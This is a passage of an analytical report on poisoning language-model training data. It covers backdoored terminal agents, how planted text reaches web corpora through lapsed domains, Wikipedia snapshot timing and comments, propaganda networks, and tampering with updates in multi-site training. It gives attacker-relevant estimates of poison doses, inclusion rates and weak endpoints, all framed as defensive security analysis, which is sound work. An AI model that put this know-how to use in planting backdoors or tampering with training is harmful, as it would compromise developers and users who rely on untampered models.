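Hu's post-training was light by commercial standards. The reinforcement learning used only 200 tasks, and the agent had to solve each with a single command. Zhan and colleagues used 1,600 multi-step tasks, and a remnant of the backdoor survived, but their attacker had trained the model directly. Nobody has yet put a model with poisoned pretraining data through post-training at a frontier developer's scale.

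### Capability tests found nothing

The poison had no visible effect on the models' general abilities. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on five standard benchmarks, and an unpoisoned model scored 58.3 per cent. After all post-training, Hu and colleagues gave the agents 300 new requests for terminal commands. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter agents began with the right command 67.2 per cent of the time, against 64.6 per cent for the clean agent. Their whole answer matched the reference in 11.5 per cent of cases, against 11.9 per cent for the clean agent.

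No poisoned agent produced the payload in any of these 300 tasks. The team also removed the rare trigger from the requests it had written for that trigger, and the payload then appeared in at most 0.06 per cent of answers. A developer would be very unlikely to notice the backdoor in ordinary testing, but screening each command before the agent runs it doesn't require finding the trigger first.

### Half a million documents

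At 0.1 per cent, the attack used far more poisoned documents than the 250-document experiment. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of poison in the 4-billion-parameter model, using the rare trigger and one run for each amount. The smallest amount was 2,500 documents, or 0.0005 per cent of the corpus. A share of 0.1 per cent is 200 times as large, or about 500,000 documents.

In the run Hu and colleagues used for comparison, the full dose gave a Pass@32 of 20.0 per cent. This fell to 0.8 per cent with 50,000 documents and 1.4 per cent with 2,500. The smaller dose is unlikely to have been more effective, and they attribute the difference to chance. The 1.4 per cent represents 14 of 1,000 requests, and the Pass@1 was 0.07 per cent. The same tasks without the trigger produced no payloads, so the backdoor was probably real, but an attacker could do little with it.

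Comparing document counts slightly exaggerates the contrast with the earlier experiment, because Hu's documents were shorter. The 2,500 documents made up 0.0005 per cent of 100 billion tokens, which is 500,000 tokens, or about 200 each. Souly's averaged 1,680, so Souly's 250 documents, with 420,000 tokens in total, are best compared with Hu's 2,500. With similar amounts of poisoned text, Souly's backdoor reliably produced gibberish, while Hu's was almost useless after post-training. Hu's unsuccessful 250-document runs used only about 50,000 tokens of poison, less than the amount that had failed to produce even gibberish in Souly's experiment.

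The dose that produced a useful payload was therefore 2,000 times as large as the 250-document dose when measured in documents, and about 240 times as large in tokens. An attacker may need less. For the ordinary trigger, which was much the stronger of the two, the team tested the 4-billion-parameter model with only 250 documents and about 500,000, so the smallest effective dose could be anywhere in that range.

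It is also unclear how the number of poisoned documents needed would change with a larger corpus. For simple payloads, it stays nearly constant as the corpus grows. Hu's main experiment can't show whether this holds when the payload is a command, because every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.1 per cent was always about 500,000 documents.

A few additional runs used smaller corpora for the smaller models, but they don't settle the matter. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, Pass@32 was 0.6 per cent for the 0.6-billion model on 15 billion tokens, 20.8 per cent for the 1.7-billion model on 40 billion, and 0.8 per cent for the 4-billion model on 100 billion. The 1.7-billion model averaged only 4.0 per cent in the main experiment, even though that experiment used more poisoned documents and they made up a larger share of the text. Each additional result comes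 from a single run, so chance may account for much of the difference.

How many documents an attacker needs depends on whether the backdoor requires a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed percentage of the training data. Suppose a developer trains on 10 trillion tokens. If the number matters, the attacker still needs about 500,000 documents. If the percentage matters, 0.1 per cent is 10 billion tokens, or about 50 million documents of the length that Hu's team used. A language model can write either amount, but the attacker also has to get the documents into the developer's corpus.

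## Getting planted text into a training corpus

In the experiments described so far, the researchers added the poison to the corpus themselves. An attacker outside the company can only publish it online and hope it reaches the corpus. A crawler must visit the page, extraction software must keep the poisoned passage when it strips away menus and layout, and the developer's filters must accept the page. Most early research skipped these steps. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) noted that a vast literature had assumed an attacker could change the training data, and they set out to check whether this was possible in practice.

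### Lapsed domains and Wikipedia snapshots

The research began with public datasets of captioned images. Because of storage, privacy and copyright concerns, the maintainers often publish only a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures later. Some website owners let their domain names lapse in the meantime, and anyone can then buy them and serve different pictures from the old addresses.

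In 2023, an attacker could have spent $60 on lapsed domains and controlled at least 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 408 million images. Researchers bought six lapsed domains for each of ten such datasets, served no images from them and logged the requests to see whether people still downloaded the datasets. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a simulation, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025 per cent) in their own copy of LAION-400M, which made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60 per cent of the time. They searched two of the datasets for signs of earlier attempts at this attack and found none.

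This attack matters less for text. Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies much of the text in open training corpora, stores each page's content when its crawler visits, so a later change to the page doesn't alter the stored copy.

An attacker could plant text through Wikipedia by editing an article just before it is copied into one of the periodic snapshots that developers train on. The snapshot permanently keeps whatever the article contained when it was copied. Timing matters because volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, so an edit made at a random moment would rarely reach a corpus. Carlini and colleagues found that an outsider could predict when an article would be copied to within about an hour, and that about a third of reversions take longer than that. They estimated that 6.5 per cent of English articles could have carried a malicious edit into a snapshot. For 35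 other language editions, the estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent. They made no edits, and they expected account bans and limits on rapid editing to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

Wikipedia is also a small part of a modern corpus. It supplies 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, an openly published training corpus, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. Editing 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's articles would therefore alter about 0.004 per cent of the corpus's documents, and most of the text in each would still be genuine. That could be enough for an attacker who needs a few hundred documents, but not for one who needs 0.1 per cent of the corpus.

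Maintainers have closed some of these gaps. By the time Carlini's team revised the paper, six of the image datasets had published cryptographic hashes, which are fingerprints that no longer match if a picture changes. The team had also added a hash check to the most popular download tool. The check also rejects harmless changes, such as when a website resizes or re-encodes a picture. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Three newer datasets appeared without hashes even after the paper's first release.

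For Wikipedia, the team proposed copying articles in random order or delaying each snapshot so that trusted moderators could undo bad edits first. They calculated that a one-day delay would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50 to 90 per cent. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper doesn't report any change to the snapshots. Neither remedy would work for Common Crawl, which has no trusted earlier copy to compare pages with and no moderators.

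### Comments on other people's pages

Graf and colleagues studied a channel that reaches far more of the web, the comment sections under articles and blog posts. They estimated the chance that a comment aimed at a random page would end up in a training corpus:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(filters keep the page)

P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent

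The first factor comes from a sample of 181,857 pages in Common Crawl, of which 3.4 per cent had comments. To measure the other two, the team replaced real comments with test comments in saved copies of pages and ran them through the software behind Dolma 3. The extraction step kept 71.9 per cent of the comments. In the filtering step, simple rules about things like length and repetition passed 28.8 per cent of the pages, a check for English passed 40.4 per cent of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1 per cent of what was left.

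These filters assess whole pages, so whether a short comment survives depends mostly on the article above it. Pages with their original comments survived filtering 7.2 per cent of the time, not much more often than the altered pages. The team also had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds to help them pass the filters, but the survival rate did not significantly improve.

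At 0.13 per cent, an attacker who wants 250 documents in the corpus has to try about 190,000 pages. But 96.6 per cent of those pages have nowhere to comment, so the attacker would post only 250 / (0.719 × 0.055), or about 6,300, comments. The 0.13 per cent figure includes every page with comments, though only 23 per cent of such pages accepted them from people without an account. An attacker limited to those would have to try about 820,000 pages to post the same number of comments. Moderators and spam filters would also delete some comments before a crawler came by. Graf and colleagues posted only to their own test sites, to avoid harming real ones, so nobody knows how many comments would be deleted.

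Posting 6,300 comments may not be enough to reproduce the 250-document attack. The test comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, whereas the documents in that experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. Matching their total of 420,000 tokens would take about 8,400 surviving comments, which means posting some 210,000 and trying more than six million pages. The 6,300 figure might still be closer if success depends on how many separate training steps include some poison, as Souly and colleagues suggested. But nobody has tested poison in such small pieces, each surrounded by somebody else's text.

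The agent backdoor needed far more poison. Its full dose was 100 million tokens, or two million surviving comments. To get that many, an attacker would have to try 1.5 billion pages and post about 50 million comments. A monthly release of Common Crawl holds only about 2 billion pages, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). Comments alone could not deliver that attack unless a much smaller dose turns out to be enough.

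Advertisements failed as a way to plant text, although they look like an easier way to buy space on other people's pages. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no advertiser's text in any of them. Advertisements load through scripts that run in the reader's browser, and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run scripts. When the team loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most of the advertisements appeared, but in sealed frames that text extraction can't read.

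### What rewriting removes

Some developers now have a language model paraphrase web pages to improve their quality before training on them. The paraphrasing also removes some kinds of poison. Graf and colleagues planted four kinds in pages that had passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite each paragraph. Poison meant to teach gibberish survived in 1.2 per cent of documents and poison meant to make a model repeat its instructions in 1.0 per cent, but claims that one product was better than another survived in 65.3 per cent.

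The fourth kind paired a trigger with an answer to a harmful request. The harmful content survived rewriting in 70 per cent of documents, but the trigger survived in only 6.7 per cent. A paraphrase can drop a meaningless string without changing the meaning of the text, so rewriting may be a better defence against backdoors than against planted opinions.

Rewriting would probably have stopped most of the poison in the 250-document experiment, because that poison also taught the model to produce gibberish. The most effective poison in the agent experiment was ordinary prose, so it was more like the claims that survived rewriting. The stronger trigger in that experiment was also an ordinary string, which a paraphrase might well keep, though nobody has tested this. Rewriting gives much less protection if the developer also trains on the original pages.

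### Why two studies disagree about model size

Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another in models of different sizes, and the larger models kept less of it after fine-tuning. At a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent, fine-tuning cut the preference from 18.6 to 7.4 percentage points above a clean model's in the smallest model, and from 19.0 to 2.6 in the largest. The agent backdoor, by contrast, became stronger as models grew.

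The falling trend is clearest at the highest dose, 0.001 per cent poison. Before fine-tuning, the effect grew with model size, from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. Fine-tuning reduced it to 1.8 points in the smallest and 2.3 in the largest, so the largest model lost more of the effect. Each score is based on 20 test questions for each of three pairs of companies, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

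Differences in the amount of training text do not explain the disagreement. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens. Graf's team used about 40 tokens per weight, so their largest model was trained on 20 times as much poisoned text as their smallest. That should have helped the larger model keep the preference, yet it kept a smaller share of it.

A more promising explanation is that a planted preference has no trigger. Any fine-tuning example that teaches a model to compare things fairly works against the preference, and a larger model may apply that lesson more widely. Clean examples rarely contain a backdoor's trigger, however.

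The two teams also measured different things. Graf's team checked which of two answers the model assigned the higher probability, a test that can detect an association even in a very weak model. Hu's team counted an attack as successful only if the agent produced a complete command. A small model might have stored the association but lacked the ability to act on it, in which case part of the rise in attack success with model size reflects general competence rather than better retention.

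The model sizes also barely overlap, since one series ends at 1.3 billion weights and the other runs from 0.6 billion to 4 billion. Planting a preference and a backdoor in the same models would largely settle the question. Until someone does, it seems reasonable to expect larger models to lose planted opinions more readily than backdoors, but not to rely on it.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, is the nearest thing to a real attempt at poisoning pretraining data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) recounts that the French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024 as a coordinated system of more than 190 sites. The sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), and they published about 3.6 million articles in 2024.

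Few people read these sites. The German broadcaster DW reports that some have only around 1,000 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million visits for the Russian state channel RT. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, concluded that the intended readers were probably language models, and named the tactic "LLM grooming". It inferred this from the volume of text and the lack of an audience, but a network that was paid per article might also publish a lot of text that few people read.

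A different Russian operation provides more direct evidence of such an aim. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported on 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a contractor under US, British and EU sanctions. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises the documents, which describe plans for websites that would influence both search engines and chatbots, including about 200,000 pages aimed at Germany. The agency built at least three imitations of Wikipedia, which their hosting company later blocked.

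Governments have acted mainly against the people involved. In July 2025 the EU sanctioned Yevgeny Shevchenko and his web company Tigerweb, which VIGINUM had linked to the network. In its notice, the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, accuses the company of spreading pro-Russian content in several Western countries. The notice doesn't establish that this content changed any model.

### Training or live search?

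In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, according to the AI Incident Database. Gizmodo reported that the chatbots repeated the falsehood in 33.55 per cent of answers, debunked it in 48.22 per cent and gave no real answer in the rest. Seven of the ten cited Pravda articles directly.

Those citations suggest that the chatbots found the articles by searching the web while answering, since a model that had only learned a claim in training could not normally give a working link to it. Only the effect of training could be an implant, because a trained model keeps what it has learned, while a chatbot's operator can block a site from search results in an afternoon.

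In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed both NewsGuard's number and its explanation. They objected that NewsGuard had not published its full set of questions, had worded some to get past safety filters and had counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. In their own test, four chatbots gave 416 answers to 13 questions, and only 5 per cent supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site, but only four of those used it to support the claim.

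All 34 citations came in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had run into "data voids", subjects on which a search finds little except unreliable pages. They argue that if grooming had worked, the citations would have appeared across all kinds of question. That is good evidence about search, but 13 questions in English can't rule out a small training effect. Manipulation is also possible in a data void, since someone can invent an event precisely because nobody else will have written about it.

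The timing also makes it less likely that training explains these early test results. DFRLab found that Common Crawl had archived only 37 articles from the network's English-language site by November 2024, and chatbots on sale in early 2025 had probably finished pretraining before that November. This isn't conclusive, because developers also run their own crawlers and the network publishes in many languages.

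By November 2025 the number of articles had risen to about 40,000. Comparing this with the 250 documents in the backdoor experiment is misleading, because the articles contain no known trigger and mostly make claims that other text contradicts. They would make up at most 0.002 per cent of the pages in one Common Crawl release. Any effect is likely to be largest on subjects that nobody else writes about.

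In April 2026 it was still unknown whether any model had learned from them. DFRLab tests for this by giving a model the opening of an article and checking whether it completes the rest word for word. The test requires a large open model without post-training, and the one DFRLab used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, had no training data from after December 2023. It reproduced an RT article from January 2023 almost exactly. DFRLab nevertheless describes training data as "already compromised" and says that only a full retrain could remove such material. The first claim is fair if it refers to the archive, but there is no evidence yet of an effect on a model. The second is too strong, because ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the preferences that Graf's team had planted.

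The search problem remains. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a report from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), tested two current models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, on claims that only Kremlin-aligned sites had covered. Both repeated the claim in about 70 per cent of answers. Mistral presented it as true in 48 per cent of those cases and Claude in 28 per cent. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because GDI chose subjects that had no reliable coverage.

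### Filtering by site

The obvious defence is to drop known propaganda sites from the corpus, and at least one developer has done so. *TildeOpen LLM* reports that the developer of a multilingual model removed EU-sanctioned domains and the Pravda network from its training data, then filtered other Russian-language text by topic.

However, blocking a site doesn't block its claims when other sites repeat them. For *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained reviewers labeled 2,183 search results in nine languages. A list of known propaganda outlets missed most of the results that supported Russian narratives, because mainstream sites carried those narratives too. When GDI blocked 191 sites from Claude's search, the sites almost vanished from the results, but Claude's answers agreed with the false claims about as often as before. The test covered only 34 pairs of answers.

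Wikipedia can spread the material too. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia contributors had regularly cited Pravda sites as sources. A developer who blocks the Pravda sites but trains on Wikipedia may still collect their claims.

### State media that did change a model

The evidence of a training effect is better for state media that operates openly. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared articles scripted or selected by the Chinese state with CulturaX, an open training corpus. It found extensive overlap in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese-language part. The share reached almost 24 per cent among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites,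 so most of the text had spread by copying.

Waight and colleagues then continued pretraining a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, the model answered Chinese-language questions about China's politics more favourably than the original model almost 80 per cent of the time. Other Chinese text had a weaker effect. Commercial models could also complete distinctive phrases from state media, and they described China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Together, these results make state media the most likely explanation for that difference, though, as they acknowledge, no single result proves it.

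Waight and colleagues also report on the project's website that the gap between Chinese and English answers grows with model size, which is a reason to doubt that large models always lose a planted preference. The language of the question may work a little like a trigger, since English fine-tuning would do less to correct a model's answers in Chinese.

A government that controls its media can put millions of documents into a training corpus without breaking into anything. Its share is largest in languages with little other text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media made up as much as 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur text in a widely used web corpus. The researchers think this influence has so far been unintentional. That makes it a poor model for a covert attack, but it helps show how much text a state can get into a corpus.

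### Cheap to enter, slow to work and hard to aim

Publishing costs a capable state almost nothing, and even the 3.6 million articles that the Pravda network put out in a year are mostly automated copies. The delay is a bigger problem. The network's English-language site dates from 2023, but Common Crawl didn't begin archiving it heavily until late 2024, and in 2026 outside researchers still couldn't tell whether any model had learned from it. Attackers can try a trigger on each new model as it comes out, but if nothing happens, they won't know which step failed and must wait for another training run.

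Which text reaches a model also seems to depend partly on luck. DFRLab found nearly 10,000 archived pages from a Russian site called Reliable Russian News, but could not get Llama to reproduce any of them. The RT article that Llama reproduced had appeared in the archive at least 17 times. Glassbridge, a network of sites run by Chinese public relations firms, appeared in Common Crawl mostly as empty pages because its sites loaded their articles with scripts.

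Even text that a model is trained on may not have the expected effect. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compared four models fine-tuned differently from the same base. When asked in Russian, the one adapted for Ukrainian speakers resisted Russian wartime narratives least, and the one adapted for Russian speakers rejected them most strongly.

The attacker also cannot choose who collects the text. Any developer who crawls the open web or downloads Common Crawl can pick up the poison, including developers in the attacker's own country. DFRLab expects smaller developers and makers of open models to be the most exposed, because they rely more on public archives and filter them less. A state that poisoned the web to reach one American company could end up with the same backdoor in its own companies' models and in foreign open models that its ministries use.

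A state that plants poisoned pages could warn its own developers to leave them out. But each warning would increase the number of people who know about the poisoning, and a leaked list of excluded pages would show investigators where the poison is. The pages are also public, and in most of the attacks tested so far they contain the trigger. A rival intelligence service that found them could use the backdoor against the state that planted it.

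## The links between training sites and the states that tap them

Altering updates would avoid two drawbacks of poisoned web pages, because the changes would reach only the chosen developer and would take effect while its model was still training. But an attacker could do this only if that developer trains at several sites.

Developers spread training out mainly because one place can't supply enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* concluded that a 10-gigawatt training run split among 23 sites along a 4,800 km fibre network was technically feasible.

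### Fairwater: many chips in step

In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had connected a new data centre in Atlanta to one in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles away according to GeekWire. Both belong to Microsoft's Fairwater family of sites, each designed to hold hundreds of thousands of NVIDIA chips. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network between the sites, the AI WAN, for which the company has deployed 120,000 miles of fibre, some of it new and some of it older cable the company already owned.

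Training uses the conventional method, in which all the chips exchange results and update the model at the same time. If one part of the system is slow, the rest sit idle.

Distance adds little delay between training sites, since light takes about 6 milliseconds to travel 700 miles through optical fiber. The amount of data is a bigger obstacle. A model with a trillion weights has two terabytes of gradients at 16 bits each. *Training over 50km 800GE Links with PTX Routers* (Shokarev, 2025) describes joining two clusters with links that carry 800 gigabits per second. One such link would take 20 seconds to send those gradients once, so conventional training between distant sites needs a great many links in parallel.

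### Decoupled DiLoCo: sites that mostly work alone

Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo, announced in April 2026, sends far less data. It divides the weights into 24 fragments. At every training step, each site, or "learner", sends one fragment to a central program called the syncer, so it sends any given fragment once every 24 steps.

The syncer keeps the master copy of the model. When a fragment arrives from learner k, the syncer compares it with the master version from 24 steps earlier:

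g_k = w_master − w_k

The difference, g_k, is the learner's update for that fragment. The syncer combines the updates from all the learners, changes the master copy and sends back the new fragment, which each learner uses to overwrite its own version. The learners keep training during the exchange, which can take up to two steps without delaying them.

At 16 bits per weight, a model with 12 billion weights takes up 24 gigabytes, or 192 gigabits. Sending all of it takes 38 seconds at 5 gigabits per second and 96 seconds at 2, and conventional training would have to exchange that much at every step. An average fragment is only one gigabyte, which takes between 1.6 and 4 seconds to send at those speeds, and the chips keep working during the transfer.

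Google DeepMind has done this in practice. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that the team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions using 2 to 5 gigabits per second of bandwidth, and that training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* calls this comparison, which favors the new system, "somewhat contrived" because a company planning a large conventional run would install more bandwidth first.

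The announcement's best-known figures, 0.84 gigabits per second against 198 for conventional training, come from a simulation of a smaller model with 5 billion weights in eight data centres. They depend on the assumptions that each step takes one second and that chips spend 95 per cent of their time computing. The lower figure includes compression of each number from 16 bits to 4. Without compression, the system needs 3.3 gigabits per second, so the method reduces the bandwidth needed 60-fold and compression reduces it by another factor of four.

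### What the syncer means for an attacker

The syncer does only simple arithmetic, so it runs on ordinary processors without AI chips. The team split it into parts, one for each learner, and the parts combine their results. Together, the machines running these parts hold the whole model and control how it changes, so these endpoints are more valuable to an attacker than any one link.

For most of the model, the syncer doesn't take a plain average. It averages the lengths of the updates and their directions separately, then multiplies the two:

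combined update = (average length) × (average direction, rescaled to length 1)

The team chose this rule because it trained better with many learners, but it also changes what tampering can do. Suppose seven of eight learners send honest updates of length 1, all at right angles to one another (the paper found that real updates nearly are), and the eighth sends a false update of length 100. A plain average would point almost entirely in the false direction. Under the syncer's rule, the false update makes the combined step about 13 times too long but supplies only one of the eight directions, so it is more likely to disrupt training than to steer it. The proof by Blanchard and colleagues that one dishonest contributor can dictate the result covers only fixed weighted sums, so it doesn't apply here. An attacker could still send false updates of normal length. The syncer also gives more weight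 to learners that report having processed more tokens, so those reports need protection too.

Tampering with the return traffic also has a limited effect. A learner that receives an altered fragment writes it into its own copy of the model, but the master copy doesn't change. When the learner next sends that fragment, the alteration reaches the syncer as part of one update among eight, so the other seven dilute it. To avoid this dilution, an attacker would have to alter what every learner receives or get into the syncer itself.

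Some messages are much larger than a fragment. A learner that rejoins after a long failure copies another learner's weights and its training software's running averages, which together are about three times the size of the model. For a model with 12 billion 16-bit weights, that is 72 gigabytes, which takes two to five minutes to send at the speeds above.

Because the system sends weights rather than gradients, an eavesdropper can steal the model by copying the traffic. Someone who could read one learner's fragments for 24 steps would have a nearly complete copy, missing only small changes made between the first fragment and the last. So Google has a strong reason to encrypt these links even if it isn't concerned about implants.

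The syncer also keeps a log of which learners took part in each update and when, which lets the team rerun the training and get bit-for-bit identical weights. If someone had altered an update in transit during the original run, a rerun on clean links would therefore end with different weights. Rerunning all of pretraining would cost about as much as the original run, but a developer could check short stretches between saved copies.

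### Which models developers have trained across sites

Google has published the clearest evidence of training a model across several sites. *Gemini* (2023) reports that the company trained Gemini Ultra on chips in several data centres, and *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same arrangement for a later generation of models. Both runs used conventional, synchronous training.

The sites used to train the first Gemini may have been close together. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* says it isn't clear how many there were or how far apart they were. SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training* describes one of Google's two main regions for training across sites, around Council Bluffs and Omaha, as three sites about 15 miles from each other and a fourth about 50 miles away.

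OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is a less certain case. *GPT 4.5* reproduces remarks by Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, who said that no single cluster had enough computing power for the model. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* therefore counts both GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as models trained across several clusters. But clusters can share a campus, in which case the traffic between them need not leave the owner's land.

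Conventional training works at Fairwater's distances. NVIDIA trained its 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 model across two data centres about 1,000 km apart at over 96 per cent of the speed it got in one. The demonstration used about 3,000 chips, a small fraction of the number used in a frontier run.

Other developers still train at a single site. Meta trained Muse Wonder, a frontier model from 2026, at New Albany, Ohio, where miles of fibre connect several buildings. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes the connected buildings as a single machine.

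As of late 2026, Gemini 2.5 appears to be the newest frontier model whose developer has confirmed training it across data centres. Microsoft hasn't named a model trained jointly in Wisconsin and Atlanta, and Google presents Decoupled DiLoCo as one of several approaches it is exploring. Developers publish little about their training, so there may well be other cases. But an attacker planning to alter updates can't assume that the next model will have long-distance links to attack, whereas nearly every developer collects text from the web.

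### MUSCULAR

States have tapped links between data centres before. In October 2013 the *Washington Post*, using documents from the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden, reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were copying traffic between Google's data centres and between Yahoo's, under a programme called MUSCULAR. According to the *Post*, a telecommunications company gave them secret access to a cable or switch outside the United States. GCHQ kept three to five days of traffic in a buffer, and software picked out what the agencies wanted. In one 30-day period, the NSA sent more than 181 million records from the programme to its headquarters.

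Google encrypted the connection between a user's browser and its outer servers, but the traffic inside its network was readable. One NSA slide showed where the encryption stopped, with a smiling face beside the spot. The companies had assumed their fibre was safe because it was private, which is a reason not to assume that an AI network described as "dedicated" is secure.

Google was already encrypting these links and had sped up the work after the first Snowden stories that summer. Yahoo finished encrypting its own by the end of March 2014. Microsoft, which the *Post* had not named as a target, promised in December 2013 to do the same for its main services.

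### Copying traffic and altering it

MUSCULAR shows that a state can read traffic between data centres, but reading traffic is much easier than altering it. Someone who taps a fibre can divert a little of the light and let the rest continue. The receiver still gets every bit, and the eavesdropper can store the copy and study it for days.

To alter the traffic, an intruder has to break the line and install equipment that receives all the data, changes the chosen numbers and sends everything on. The equipment must keep up with the full speed of the link and recognise which bytes belong to which weights as they pass through. Any interruption during installation may set off an alarm.

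States can alter ordinary web traffic in transit. In 2015 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, described a system it called the Great Cannon, which it attributed to the Chinese government. The system intercepted some requests to servers of the Chinese company Baidu and answered with a malicious script that made the requesting browsers flood two other websites with traffic. However, those connections were unencrypted, and replacing a small script in a web page is far easier than changing selected numbers in a stream of gradients.

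### Attackers inside network equipment

An intruder can tap a link without touching the cable by controlling a device that handles its traffic. In December 2015 Juniper, a maker of network equipment, disclosed that it had found unauthorised code in the software of its NetScreen firewalls. One change let anyone who knew a secret password log in as an administrator. Another replaced a constant in the firewall's random number generator. Whoever had chosen the new constant could predict the numbers that followed and work out the keys to virtual private networks, the encrypted tunnels that companies use to join their offices.

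Checkoway and colleagues analyzed the code in 2016 and found that the altered constant let the attacker decrypt recorded traffic without sending the firewall anything. The constant had first appeared in a 2012 version and went unnoticed for about three years. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that people involved in Juniper's investigation blamed APT5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government.

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group that broke into telephone and internet companies. In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said hackers affiliated with China had stolen call records from several US carriers and intercepted the communications of a limited number of people, most of them in government or politics. In August 2025 agencies from the United States and twelve other countries described wider activity that overlapped with Salt Typhoon's. They said Chinese state-sponsored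 hackers had changed the settings of large backbone routers to keep long-term access, and they named three Chinese companies as suppliers to China's intelligence services. China denies involvement.

These hackers mostly got in through known flaws that the owners hadn't fixed, so even the equipment at the centre of a national network may be poorly maintained. They also got into US carriers' networks without any legal power over the carriers. That matters because Fairwater's links, and those in the Decoupled DiLoCo experiment, run inside the United States, where a foreign government can't order a carrier to cooperate.

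In both cases the public evidence is of attackers reading traffic. Nobody has reported that either group rewrote its contents on the way through.

### How a receiver detects a changed frame

MACsec is a standard way to protect a link between two network devices. The devices share a secret key and send data in frames, which are blocks of up to a few thousand bytes. For each frame, the sender encrypts the contents, then uses the key to calculate a 16-byte tag from the encrypted contents, the addresses and a frame number. The receiver repeats the calculation. If anyone has changed even one bit, the tags won't match, and the receiver discards the frame. An intruder without the key would have to guess the tag, and the chance of guessing correctly is about one in 3 × 10^38.

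The tag makes this authenticated encryption. Secrecy alone would not be enough. Some common forms of encryption scramble each bit separately, so flipping a bit of the encrypted message flips the same bit of the original. The first bit of a 16-bit weight or gradient is its sign, so an intruder who knew where a number sat in the message could turn 0.3 into −0.3 without being able to read it. With a tag, the receiver would detect the change and discard the frame.

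The frame number stops an intruder from resending a valid frame recorded earlier. It must never repeat under the same key, but at 800 gigabits per second, with 1,500-byte frames, a sender uses up all the values of a 32-bit counter in about a minute. The standard therefore has a 64-bit version, which would last for thousands of years at that speed.

MACsec protects one link at a time, and this is its main limitation. If the traffic passes through a router on its way from Wisconsin to Atlanta, that router normally checks and decrypts every frame, decides where to send it, then encrypts it again with the key for the next link. Inside the router the updates are unprotected, and an intruder there could change them before the router calculated a new and perfectly valid tag. Each such router is an endpoint in the sense used here. (The amplifiers that boost the light along a cable are not, because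 they never decrypt anything.)

Encryption between the servers closes this gap. The sending server encrypts the update and only the receiving server can decrypt it, so the routers in between cannot read it, and any change they make would be detected.

### What Microsoft and Google document

Microsoft's *Define network encryption requirements* says the company applies MACsec when Azure traffic between data centres leaves the physical boundaries Microsoft controls. Microsoft's general guide to Azure encryption adds that this is on by default for traffic within and between regions. Neither document mentions the AI WAN. *Infinite scale*, which explains that network's architecture, doesn't discuss encryption, and neither does Microsoft's other account of Fairwater.

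It would be surprising if Microsoft had exempted its most valuable traffic from a rule that covers ordinary customers. But the AI WAN is a separate network designed for speed, and public sources don't establish whether the rule applies to it.

Google similarly says in its documentation that it encrypts and authenticates data that leaves the physical areas it controls. It has also published PSP, a protocol that its network cards use to encrypt traffic from one server to another, so the data stays protected as it passes through routers. Douillard writes that Decoupled DiLoCo can use existing connections between data centres, so Google's general encryption rule presumably covers it, but this isn't stated in the announcement.

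### From the link to the endpoint

On a link with authenticated encryption, an intruder with access only to the cable can delay or block traffic but can't make the receiver accept altered data. To alter an update, the intruder needs the keys or control of a device that holds the update unencrypted.

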